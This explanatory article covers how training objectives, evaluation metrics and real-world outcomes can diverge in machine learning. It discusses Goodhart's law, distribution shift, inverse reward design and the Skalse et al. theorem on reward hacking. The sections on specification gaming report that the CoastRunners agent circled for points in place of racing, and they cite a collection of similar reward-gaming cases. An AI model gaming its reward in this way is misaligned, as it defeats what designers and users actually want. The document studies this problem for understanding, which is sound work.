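# Whether objectives, evaluation metrics and real-world outcomes stay correlated when the context changes

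## Goals, objectives, metrics and outcomes

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the program to raise or lower a number, called the objective, which a computer must be able to calculate thousands or millions of times. Designers can seldom calculate what they want in this way, so they choose something close to it, such as points in a game, clicks on a page, or agreement with people's past decisions. They or others then test the program with a score, called an evaluation metric, and a company or public body puts the program to use because of that score. People mostly assume that the objective, the metric and the real-world outcome rise and fall together, and that they will continue to do so when the program moves from the setting where its designers chose the objective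 to the setting where it does its work.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator that is simple enough to illustrate most of the definitions. In it, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of traffic among a larger number of simulated human drivers. The designers want everyone's journeys to be short, so they care about the total commute time of all vehicles. Average vehicle speed is a natural quantity to train the cars on, because higher speeds correlate with better conditions in ordinary human traffic.

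The *intended goal* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the simulator, it is a short total commute. The *specified objective* is the quantity the designers train or instruct the system to increase, here average speed. An *evaluation metric* is the score people use to judge the system before or during use. Someone testing the cars might measure average speed again, over simulated rush hours not used in training, or count how many cars pass a certain point in an hour. The *outcome* is what happens in the world once the system is in use, judged by the intended goal. For a real city, it would be the hours commuters spend on the road. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, whether as an objective or as a metric.

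*Context* means the inputs, population, environment, users and incentives in place when people train, test or use a system. A simulated road whose drivers follow a standard model of human driving is one context. The same road layout in a real city is another, and so is that city three years later, when drivers have learned that a self-driving car always lets them merge.

Unusually, the researchers have a formula for the intended goal in the simulator, so they can compute it and compare it with the proxy. Designers of a real self-driving car have no such formula and, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure.

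Average speed can rise even as total commute time gets longer. Suppose ten cars each drive 10 kilometres at 50 km/h. Each trip takes 12 minutes, for a total of 120 minutes. If nine of the cars speed up to 60 km/h and the tenth slows to 5 km/h, the average speed rises to 54.5 km/h, but the total time rises to 210 minutes, because nine trips take 10 minutes each and one takes two hours. Time is distance divided by speed, so the one very slow car adds more minutes than the nine slightly faster ones save. As long as congestion slows all the cars about equally, average speed falls as commute time rises, so nobody looking at the data would notice the problem.

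### Training, rewards and policies

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains to policymakers that an objective function is a mathematical expression whose value is high when the model does badly and low when it does well. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, a little at a time so that this value falls. Practitioners also call the function a loss or a cost, or a *reward* when higher values are better.

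Engineers normally split their data. The model learns from the *training data*, and the engineers keep back a *held-out* set to check whether it has picked up a pattern or only memorised examples. Usually both sets are random portions of one collection, which limits what the check can find. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool learned to copy the gender imbalance in that hiring: it marked down wording such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". Held-out résumés from the same hiring record would have carried the same imbalance, so a good score on them would have given no warning. (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

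*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. At each step, the system, or agent, takes an action in its current state, the environment moves to a new state, and a formula assigns a reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In the traffic case, a state is roughly the positions and speeds of the cars, an action is to speed up or slow down, and the reward is average speed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

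Sometimes nobody can write the reward formula. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. People compared two videos of the robot at a time and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and hundreds of these judgements were enough. In such cases, developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict people's preferences from their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Developers of language models do the same with ratings of text and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is a proxy tied to a particular context, because the raters judged the outputs of one particular policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a well-trained reward model to agree with the raters' real preferences on outputs of that sort, but the agreement may not hold for quite different outputs.

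### Distributions, correlation and divergence

A *probability distribution* lists everything that could happen and the probability of each item. Any policy produces a distribution of situations when it runs. Under a driving policy, for example, a car spends some share of its time in dense traffic and some on clear roads. Changing the policy changes that distribution, even if the roads and human drivers stay the same. People easily overlook this because they tend to think of a change of context as coming from outside.

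The *correlation coefficient*, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a distribution. For quantities X and Y,

r = average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y), divided by (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y),

where the standard deviation is the typical distance of a quantity from its own mean. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line tendency either way.

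A correlation depends on the distribution over which the averages in the formula are taken. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy reward as one whose r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that come up under a *base policy*, the reference behaviour. For the traffic simulator, the base policy was self-driving cars that follow a common model of human driving, and under it speed did correlate with short commutes. The definition lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. The researchers consider this an advantage, since a stricter definition would exclude most proxies that people use. However, a high r is no evidence about those situations, and speed stopped correlating with short commutes when the researchers trained the cars to maximise speed.

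To state how far a new policy has moved from the old one, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities x,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P gives more probability to actions that are improbable under Q. Suppose that at a junction the base policy Q waits half the time and goes half the time, while a newly trained policy P waits 90% of the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, which would be the same in both directions. If P ever takes an action that Q never takes, the divergence is infinite. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model near its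 starting point.

### Three links and the people who rely on them

An engineer who trains a model watches the objective and assumes that the metric will improve with it. Rudner and Toner note that most image classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of their error rate. Cross-entropy is related to the error rate but behaves better mathematically. Engineers trust that accuracy will improve along with it, and it generally does.

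An evaluator relies on a metric to predict real-world outcomes. For example, a test of self-driving cars in simulated rush-hour traffic is useful only if cars that score higher on it also do better on the road.

Buyers and regulators, who decide whether a system goes into use, depend on the link between objective and outcome because they seldom see the training run or a field trial. They often have little more than some test results and a description of what the developer optimised the system for. Rudner and Toner suggest that policymakers ask what objective the designers specified and how optimising for it could encourage perverse behaviour.

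It is tempting to get this last link free of charge by joining the other two: the objective tracks the metric, the metric tracks the outcome, so the objective must track the outcome. Correlations do not chain like that. If the objective correlates with the metric at a, and the metric with the outcome at b, all that follows is that objective and outcome correlate at no less than

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

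This floor is 0.28 when a and b are both 0.8, but about −0.02 when both are 0.7. What the engineer trained for and what the buyer gets can therefore be uncorrelated even when a and b are both fairly high. For positive a and b, the floor is above zero only when a² + b² is greater than 1. The formula also assumes that all three correlations are for the same distribution. If the engineer measured a in the simulator and the evaluator measured b in a city, there is no guaranteed floor.

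These links can still be strong in practice. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has progressed most on tasks where good-enough proxies are easy to find. A low error rate on a set of labelled pictures is an adequate proxy for recognising pictures in general, and predicting the next word of a text has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for giving sensible responses.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

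In 2018 the AI company DeepMind introduced terms for the gap between what people want from a system and what they get. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, credited the terms to DeepMind's safety blog and remarked that the gap is not unique to machine learning, or even to software.

Rudner and Toner explain the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is the hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which is for the mug to get from one place to another in reasonable time without anything breaking. The *design specification* is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps an expression that rewards keeping clear of other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does. A law article, *The governance misspecification problem*, defines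 the revealed specification slightly differently, as the specification that best describes the system's actual behaviour, so an observer has to infer it.

The article uses the racing game CoastRunners as an example. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play it and rewarded the agent for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course. The agent found that it could score far more by driving in tight circles through the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire. Winning the race was the ideal specification, scoring points was the design specification, and driving in circles was the revealed specification. DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 similar cases, which it compared to a student copying homework answers instead of learning the material.

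In the terms used above, the ideal specification is the intended goal and the design specification is the specified objective. The revealed specification is close to the outcome, but it covers only the system's behaviour, while the outcome also depends on other factors. For example, a new suburb could lengthen commutes even if self-driving cars drove exactly as before.

The DeepMind trio also leaves out the metric, which an earlier paper from the same company includes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a suite of small test environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a *performance function* that it does not. The performance function measures whether the agent behaves safely in the intended way. When the agent does badly, the paper classifies the failure as a robustness problem if the two functions agree and as a specification problem if they differ. This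 scheme works because the designer of a toy environment can stipulate what counts as good behaviour in it. Someone testing a real system has no such function and can only use another proxy.

Regulators also write specifications, and the law article applies the same vocabulary to them. A rule's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, and the measurable terms in its text belong to the design specification. The article's best example is American export control. The US government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles. In 1991 the term meant any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers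 could link cheap uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006. The article advises lawmakers to avoid proxies where they can, but acknowledges that this is not always practical or even desirable. A speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

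### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who discuss failures of this sort usually cite Goodhart's law, and under that name they quote at least two different sentences.

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, held that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (as quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The most familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of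 British universities. She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had published nearly the same sentence a year earlier and called it Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's claim is that when someone notices two quantities moving together and tries to use one to control the other, the relation breaks down. This can happen without anyone cheating. The traffic simulator is a good example, because the relation between speed and commute time can fail there without any deception.

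Campbell was writing about people corrupting a measure when their money or careers depend on it, and he thought this also harmed the work being measured. He thought achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse. A traffic equivalent would be an operator that is paid by average speed and so keeps its cars off the congested roads where people need them.

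Strathern wrote about targets. The more a university expects its students to get an upper second-class degree, she wrote, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Her example involves no steering or fraud. Similarly, if every supplier of self-driving cars reached the same required average speed, a city could no longer use speed to choose among them, even if all the figures were honest.

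Manheim and Garrabrant describe another use of the term "Goodhart's law", common in work on AI, for a metric that helps to improve a system up to a point, after which more optimisation is useless or harmful. Here the effect depends on how much the metric is optimised, and Campbell's phrase "the more" also makes it a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence has no such qualification, and read literally it implies that no target can be a good measure. Campbell, by contrast, named the American census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and recommended that researchers study how the institutions behind them worked.

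## What it means for the relation to be stable

Campbell thought the census and the cost-of-living index held up better than most indicators, a claim about particular measures in particular settings. Anyone claiming that a proxy tracks an outcome needs to be just as specific about the proxy, the outcome, the things being compared, the expected relation, and the contexts in which it is expected to hold. "Speed is a good metric for self-driving cars" leaves most of this out. A version that could be checked, though it may well be false, is "Among the driving programs now on sale, those with a higher average speed in the simulator get more commuters to work on time in every city with a ring road."

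The relation is stable over a set of contexts if it holds in all of them. Adding contexts can only make stability harder to achieve, and almost any proxy is stable over a small enough set. Two people who disagree about whether a metric is stable may have different sets in mind.

### Cases, models, policies and interventions

A correlation also depends on which cases are used to compute it. Suppose a city tests three driving programs in light, moderate and heavy traffic. The metric is average speed, and the outcome is the share of commuters who arrive on time. Each cell in this invented table gives the speed and then the share.

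| Program | Light traffic | Moderate traffic | Heavy traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 km/h, 76% | 44 km/h, 56% | 24 km/h, 36% | 44 km/h, 56% |
| B | 60 km/h, 80% | 40 km/h, 60% | 20 km/h, 40% | 40 km/h, 60% |
| C | 56 km/h, 84% | 36 km/h, 64% | 16 km/h, 44% | 36 km/h, 64% |

Over the nine test runs, speed and punctuality correlate at 0.92, because light traffic improves both. Across the programs, the correlation is −1. A is the fastest program in all three conditions and gets the fewest people to work on time, while C is the slowest and gets the most. Speed is therefore a bad metric for choosing a program, despite the high correlation over runs. Most of the variation in the table comes from the traffic and only a little from the program, which is all the city can choose. A tester with thousands of cases and a handful of models can measure the correlation across cases much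 more easily, but a buyer needs the correlation across models to choose between them.

Research on reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. Laidlaw and colleagues measure correlation over the situations and actions that come up under one base policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a proxy as something that correlates with the true objective across a distribution of policies. A reward could meet either condition without meeting the other.

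An intervention compares one system before and after a change. If C's engineers retune it to accelerate and brake exactly like A, its speed goes up by 8 km/h and its punctuality drops by 8 points. If they give it a better route planner, both may go up. A correlation over interventions therefore depends on which changes people are likely to make, and a table of the existing programs doesn't include that information.

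### Direction, ranking and level

Write M(x) for the score that system x gets in testing and V_c(x) for the outcome when people use x in context c. Stability then comes in three strengths:

- The *direction* is stable if M and V_c correlate above zero across the systems in every context c.
- The *ranking* is stable if, whenever M(x) is greater than M(y), V_c(x) is at least as great as V_c(y) in every context c.
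- The *level* is stable if a single conversion rule f, the same in every context, turns the score into the outcome, so that V_c(x) = f(M(x)).

Suppose three programs score 60, 70 and 80 in a simulator. In one city, they get 65%, 75% and 85% of commuters to work on time. In a second city, the figures are 45%, 55% and 65%. The programs rank in the same order, but the one that scored 80 now gets 65% of commuters to work on time instead of 85%. In a third city, the figures are 55%, 50% and 70%. Their correlation with the simulator scores is still 0.72, but someone who chose the second program over the first for its higher score would get fewer commuters to work on time.

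A buyer who only wants the best of several products needs only a stable ranking. A regulator who sets a minimum score needs a stable level, because the minimum is meant to guarantee something about the outcome. Someone who compares many systems and can tolerate being wrong about some of them needs only a stable direction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about the simulators in which AI systems plan, calls safety *cardinal* when it concerns levels and *ordinal* when it concerns rankings. Researchers mostly judge a simulator by how closely its predictions match reality, which concerns levels. An exact match would also preserve the ranking of policies. But if predictions can be off by two points, a policy that scores 71 in the simulator may really be worse than one that scores 70.

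The paper also includes a formula for how far ahead a system can plan before such reversals get serious. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces when it predicts the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let ε be the designers' tolerance: they accept a reversal unless the simulator favours one policy by more than ε while reality favours the other by more than ε. No reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry real weight, is no longer than

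H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ at 0.01 and ε at 1 (the full reward for one step), H is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends H only to 101 steps, because errors compound over longer plans.

### Why correlations do not chain

The floor under the correlation between objective and outcome rises steeply as the two links get stronger: two links of 0.7 leave it just below zero, and two of 0.9 raise it to 0.62. Again, let a be the correlation of the objective with the metric, and b that of the metric with the outcome. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a short proof. Put all three quantities on a scale where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then

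objective = a × metric + √(1 − a²) × U,
outcome = b × metric + √(1 − b²) × W,

where U and W are what remains of the objective and the outcome after removing the part that goes with the metric. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

correlation of objective and outcome = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of U and W).

U and W can have any correlation from −1 to 1. At −1, the correlation between the objective and the outcome is at its lowest, and anything that raises the objective without changing the metric lowers the outcome.

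*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this geometrically. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two quantities, and these angles can add up. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 46 degrees, and two such angles add up to about 91 degrees, where the cosine is slightly negative. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, and two such angles add up to about 52 degrees, where the cosine is still about 0.62.

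When a metric is a composite score, the objective and the outcome can each correlate well with it and still be uncorrelated with each other. A reader of the econometrician David Giles's blog, commenting on Giles (2015), *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive*, showed how to construct such a case by adding two independent quantities, A and B, to get C. Suppose that a test of self-driving cars adds a speed mark to a comfort mark, and that the two marks are independent and have equal variance. Each mark then correlates with the total at 0.71. If the developer trains for speed and the passengers care about comfort, the objective and the outcome are uncorrelated.

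Paulos (2010), in *Non-Transitivity in Baseball, Medicine, Gambling and Politics*, gives an example from New York Yankees data. Triples correlate positively with hits, and hits with home runs, but triples correlate negatively with home runs. However, Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* re-examines the data and finds that the correlation between triples and home runs turns positive when one outlier is left out.

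The floor is a worst case. *When is correlation transitive* shows that if the three quantities are otherwise random, the correlation between the two ends averages ab, the product of the two links. Two links of 0.7 therefore give 0.49 on average, and two of 0.3 give 0.09. People who expect the sign to carry over will be right more often than you would expect from the floor, although they may overestimate the strength. A commenter on the post points out that anyone who knows what causes the correlations can make a better estimate than this average.

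If the objective and the outcome are connected only through the metric and both relations to it are linear, the signs of their correlations with the metric determine the sign of their correlation with each other. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that this can fail when the relations aren't linear. For example, suppose that scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the metric are equally common, that the objective is 0, 3 and 1 at those scores, and that the outcome is 3, 0 and 4. The objective and the outcome correlate with the score at 0.33 and 0.24, but with each other at −0.84.

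The correlation between objective and metric often comes from one study, perhaps a developer's own tests, and the correlation between metric and outcome from another, perhaps somebody else's field trial. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how strong both must be to guarantee a given correlation between objective and outcome. To guarantee 0.5, for instance, two equal correlations must each be about 0.87. The guarantee holds only if both studies describe the same population.

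### Proxies that are safe under every policy

A designer might hope to avoid all this by finding a proxy reward that never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, and J₂(π) for the total proxy reward. The researchers call the two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

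J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set earns the same amount of it, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner's true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but earns a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

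Even the better proxy ranks policies correctly only if the robot makes all-or-nothing choices. Suppose it can also act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 by both measures. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, earns 0.9 by the proxy and 1.9 by the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an *open set*, which means at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, any two unhackable, non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. A proxy that is unhackable over all policies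 is therefore either constant, which makes it useless, or the true reward on another scale.

Total reward is a sum, over states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If each policy is a point on a map whose coordinates are these frequencies, each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. Suppose the true reward increases fastest to the north and the proxy to the north-east. A step of two units east and one unit south then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists unless the two directions are the same, and an open set of policies always has room for a small enough version of it.

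Keeping only policies that do well by the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, does not help, because both sets still contain open sets. But Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, a finite set of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. It also proves the main theorem in another way that extends to simulators, but the result about finite sets does not carry over to them. Even for rewards, that result only shows that some safe proxy exists, so a city choosing among ten finished driving programs cannot assume that average speed is a safe one.

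One objection is that nobody needs safety over all policies, since training passes through only a tiny fraction of them. Under the definition, any reversal also counts, however small, and a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward is as worrying as the opposite. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" for this reason, and remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider the definition too restrictive.

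Experiments in small artificial environments show that a hackable proxy can often be optimised hard without being hacked. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in environments such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. The theorem would class most of those proxies as hackable, but the true reward rose and then fell under increasing optimisation in only 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they randomly drew the rewards and environments, so it does not estimate the risk for a real product.

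The theorem rules out assurance based on inspecting the reward alone. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit which policies the system can adopt or control the optimisation, for instance by limiting it. As an alternative, they suggest approaches that do not optimise a reward function.

### Six premises

When someone infers a good outcome from a good score, the inference rests on up to six premises:

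1. The metric tracks the outcome in the context where people chose it.
2. The relation also holds for the inputs, populations and environments in which people use the system.
3. Systems that score alike in testing behave alike in use.
4. Changing the metric changes the outcome.
5. The relation survives when people select or train systems for high scores.
6. The people and organisations that the metric covers do not change the relation by reacting to it.

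Not every use of a metric needs all six premises. A city that forecasts tomorrow's late arrivals from today's traffic speeds needs the first two. It also needs premises 3 and 5 when it picks a driving program by its score, and premise 4 when it tries to improve punctuality by raising speeds. Premise 6 matters once drivers or suppliers have a reason to behave differently.

Four of the premises can fail alone. Premise 2 does if a program that does well in a dry city is then used in a snowy one, where fast cars skid and block the junctions, even though nobody has retrained the program or reacted to it.

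For premise 4, suppose commutes are short on days when traffic cameras show few brake lights. The number of brake lights could reliably predict commute times in every city, but disconnecting the lights would not shorten anyone's commute.

Premise 5 is the only one that fails if a city tests a hundred equally good programs for one morning each and buys the one with the best score. The winner had lucky traffic that morning, so it will probably score about average the next day, even with the same roads and drivers.

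Only premise 6 fails if human drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The program and the roads have not changed.

Premise 1 is a special case, because if it fails there is no relation for the others to preserve. A failure of premise 3 usually shows only in a new context, since two programs with the same test results may differ only in situations that the test left out. Premise 3 can still fail while premise 2 holds. For example, test scores might predict punctuality in the snowy city quite well across fifty programs, even though two programs with identical scores perform very differently there.

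These failures often occur together. Training changes the situations that a policy gets into, so a failure of premise 5 can also bring new inputs. For example, when drivers react to a car, they change its environment. Training may also produce changes that raise the metric without improving the outcome, as in premise 4. These failures can all look the same from the outside, with a good score and a poor outcome, but their remedies differ. Tests in more cities would expose the program that cannot cope with snow, whereas the city that bought the luckiest of a hundred programs only needed to test the winner again on a second morning.

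## New inputs, populations and environments

Premise 2 requires the relation between score and outcome to hold wherever people use the system. It failed for the driving program that did well in a dry city and skidded in a snowy one. A new place can differ from the old one in several ways, and a score may still track outcomes under some of these differences but not others. Statisticians classify the differences by which part of a probability distribution changes.

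### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for what a system receives about a case, such as a patient's temperature and blood results, and y for what it has to predict, such as whether the patient has an infection. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) means the probability of y among cases with input x. With P for the old context and Q for the new one, the usual definitions are:

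- *Covariate shift*: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, a hospital starts to admit older patients, but a given set of readings indicates infection as often as before.
- *Label shift*: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). An epidemic makes the infection more common, but infected patients have the same sort of readings as infected patients had before.
- *Concept shift*: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). Doctors adopt a wider definition of the infection, so some patients now count as infected who would not have done so with the same readings a year ago.

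Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Programs that learn from examples can still do worse, because they may be badly wrong about inputs that were rare or absent in training. Their average accuracy can also drop just because the new context has more hard cases. Training a policy also produces covariate shift, since the new policy gets into different situations.

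Label shift can mislead people even when the system works as before. Suppose a detector sounds an alarm for 90% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of uninfected patients (its specificity). The developer tests it on 1,000 people, half of them infected. It sounds for 450 of the infected people and 50 of the others, so its accuracy is 90%, and 90% of its alarms are correct.

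A hospital then uses it on patients of whom 2% are infected. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the infection and the detector sounds for 18 of them. It also sounds for 98 of the 980 others. Its accuracy is still 90%, because it is right about 18 + 882 patients, but only 18 of its 116 alarms are correct, or about 15.5%. With p for the share of patients who are infected, the general formula is

share of correct alarms = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

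Accuracy stayed the same here, even though nurses would soon be answering five or six false alarms for every real one. It can also be a bad guide to which detector to buy. Suppose a rival product catches only 70% of infections but sounds for just 1% of healthy patients. Its accuracy in the developer's test is 84.5%, lower than the first detector's. At 2% prevalence its accuracy is 98.4%, and 59% of its alarms are correct. (A detector that never sounds would have an accuracy of 98%.) Which of the two products the hospital should prefer depends on how much worse a missed infection is than a wasted visit, which accuracy doesn't measure.

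A hospital that knows its own infection rate can correct for label shift by calculation. In the test, the odds that an alarm was correct were 9:1. The odds of infection have since fallen from 1:1 to 1:49, so the odds that an alarm is correct are now 9:49, which is the same 15.5%. P(y | x) has changed here too, but the hospital can calculate the change from the infection rate alone. After a concept shift, it generally can't work out the new relation between x and y without collecting new cases and finding out the right answers.

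### A reward for terrain that nobody expected

The most extreme kind of covariate shift for an objective is an input that was entirely absent from training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and avoiding grass where possible. When the robot is used, it encounters lava. Its terrain recogniser was not trained on lava and gives it a meaningless classification, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

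On every map Alice had in mind, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same driving as one that ignores it, so her leaving lava out of the reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular environment. They compare this to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

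The method, inverse reward design, works as follows:

1. Describe each route by its feature counts φ, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava that it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a route earns w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. Call Alice's written weights w̃.
2. Let the robot plan in the training environment with w̃, and record the average feature counts φ̃ of the routes it takes.
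3. Assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If Alice really wants w, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where a larger β stands for a more competent designer.
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate w is, given what she wrote: P(w | w̃) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w). P(w) is the probability before seeing her reward, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.
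5. Draw a sample of candidates from the result. In the new environment, take the route whose reward is highest under the candidate that is least favourable to it.

In step 4, the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes, because the training maps contain no lava. The lava weight then drops out of the exponential and out of Z(w), so the robot learns nothing about lava from her reward, assuming that the prior does not tie the lava weight to the others. The grass weight does not drop out, because different grass weights would have produced different routes.

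Step 5 is needed because uncertainty by itself does not make a robot careful. Suppose weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava are equally likely. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross the lava to save a few seconds. A robot that plans for the worst case counts each square of lava as −10 and goes round it.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. The researchers approximated it, either with a sample of rewards or by treating her reward as if it were a set of demonstrations of good driving in the training environment.

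"Inverse Reward Design" describes two experiments in a grid world called Lavaland. In the first, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally entered the lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. In the second, each robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in testing, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot that took the reward literally could head for squares that only looked like the target, while the other robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

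These robots received a ready-made signal for each type of terrain, including lava, which real robots would not have. In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. Inverse reward design did about as well as before when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target and the robot then planned with an incorrect map.

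A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it has not seen before, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. Their method also assumes that the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward, and that the designer's reward works well at least in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the second assumption. If the designer's reward was already bad in training, the robot will draw confident and wrong conclusions from it. The argument about lava does not depend on the algorithm. Anyone who reads a written objective can ask which situations the designer could have had in mind, and give the objective less weight in all others.

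### Accuracy on old and new test sets

For metrics, the evidence is more encouraging than the lava example. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image-recognition models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out pictures from the same collection as its training data and on pictures from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

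Before fitting a straight line, they rescaled both accuracies with the *probit* function. It replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. R² is the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
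| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
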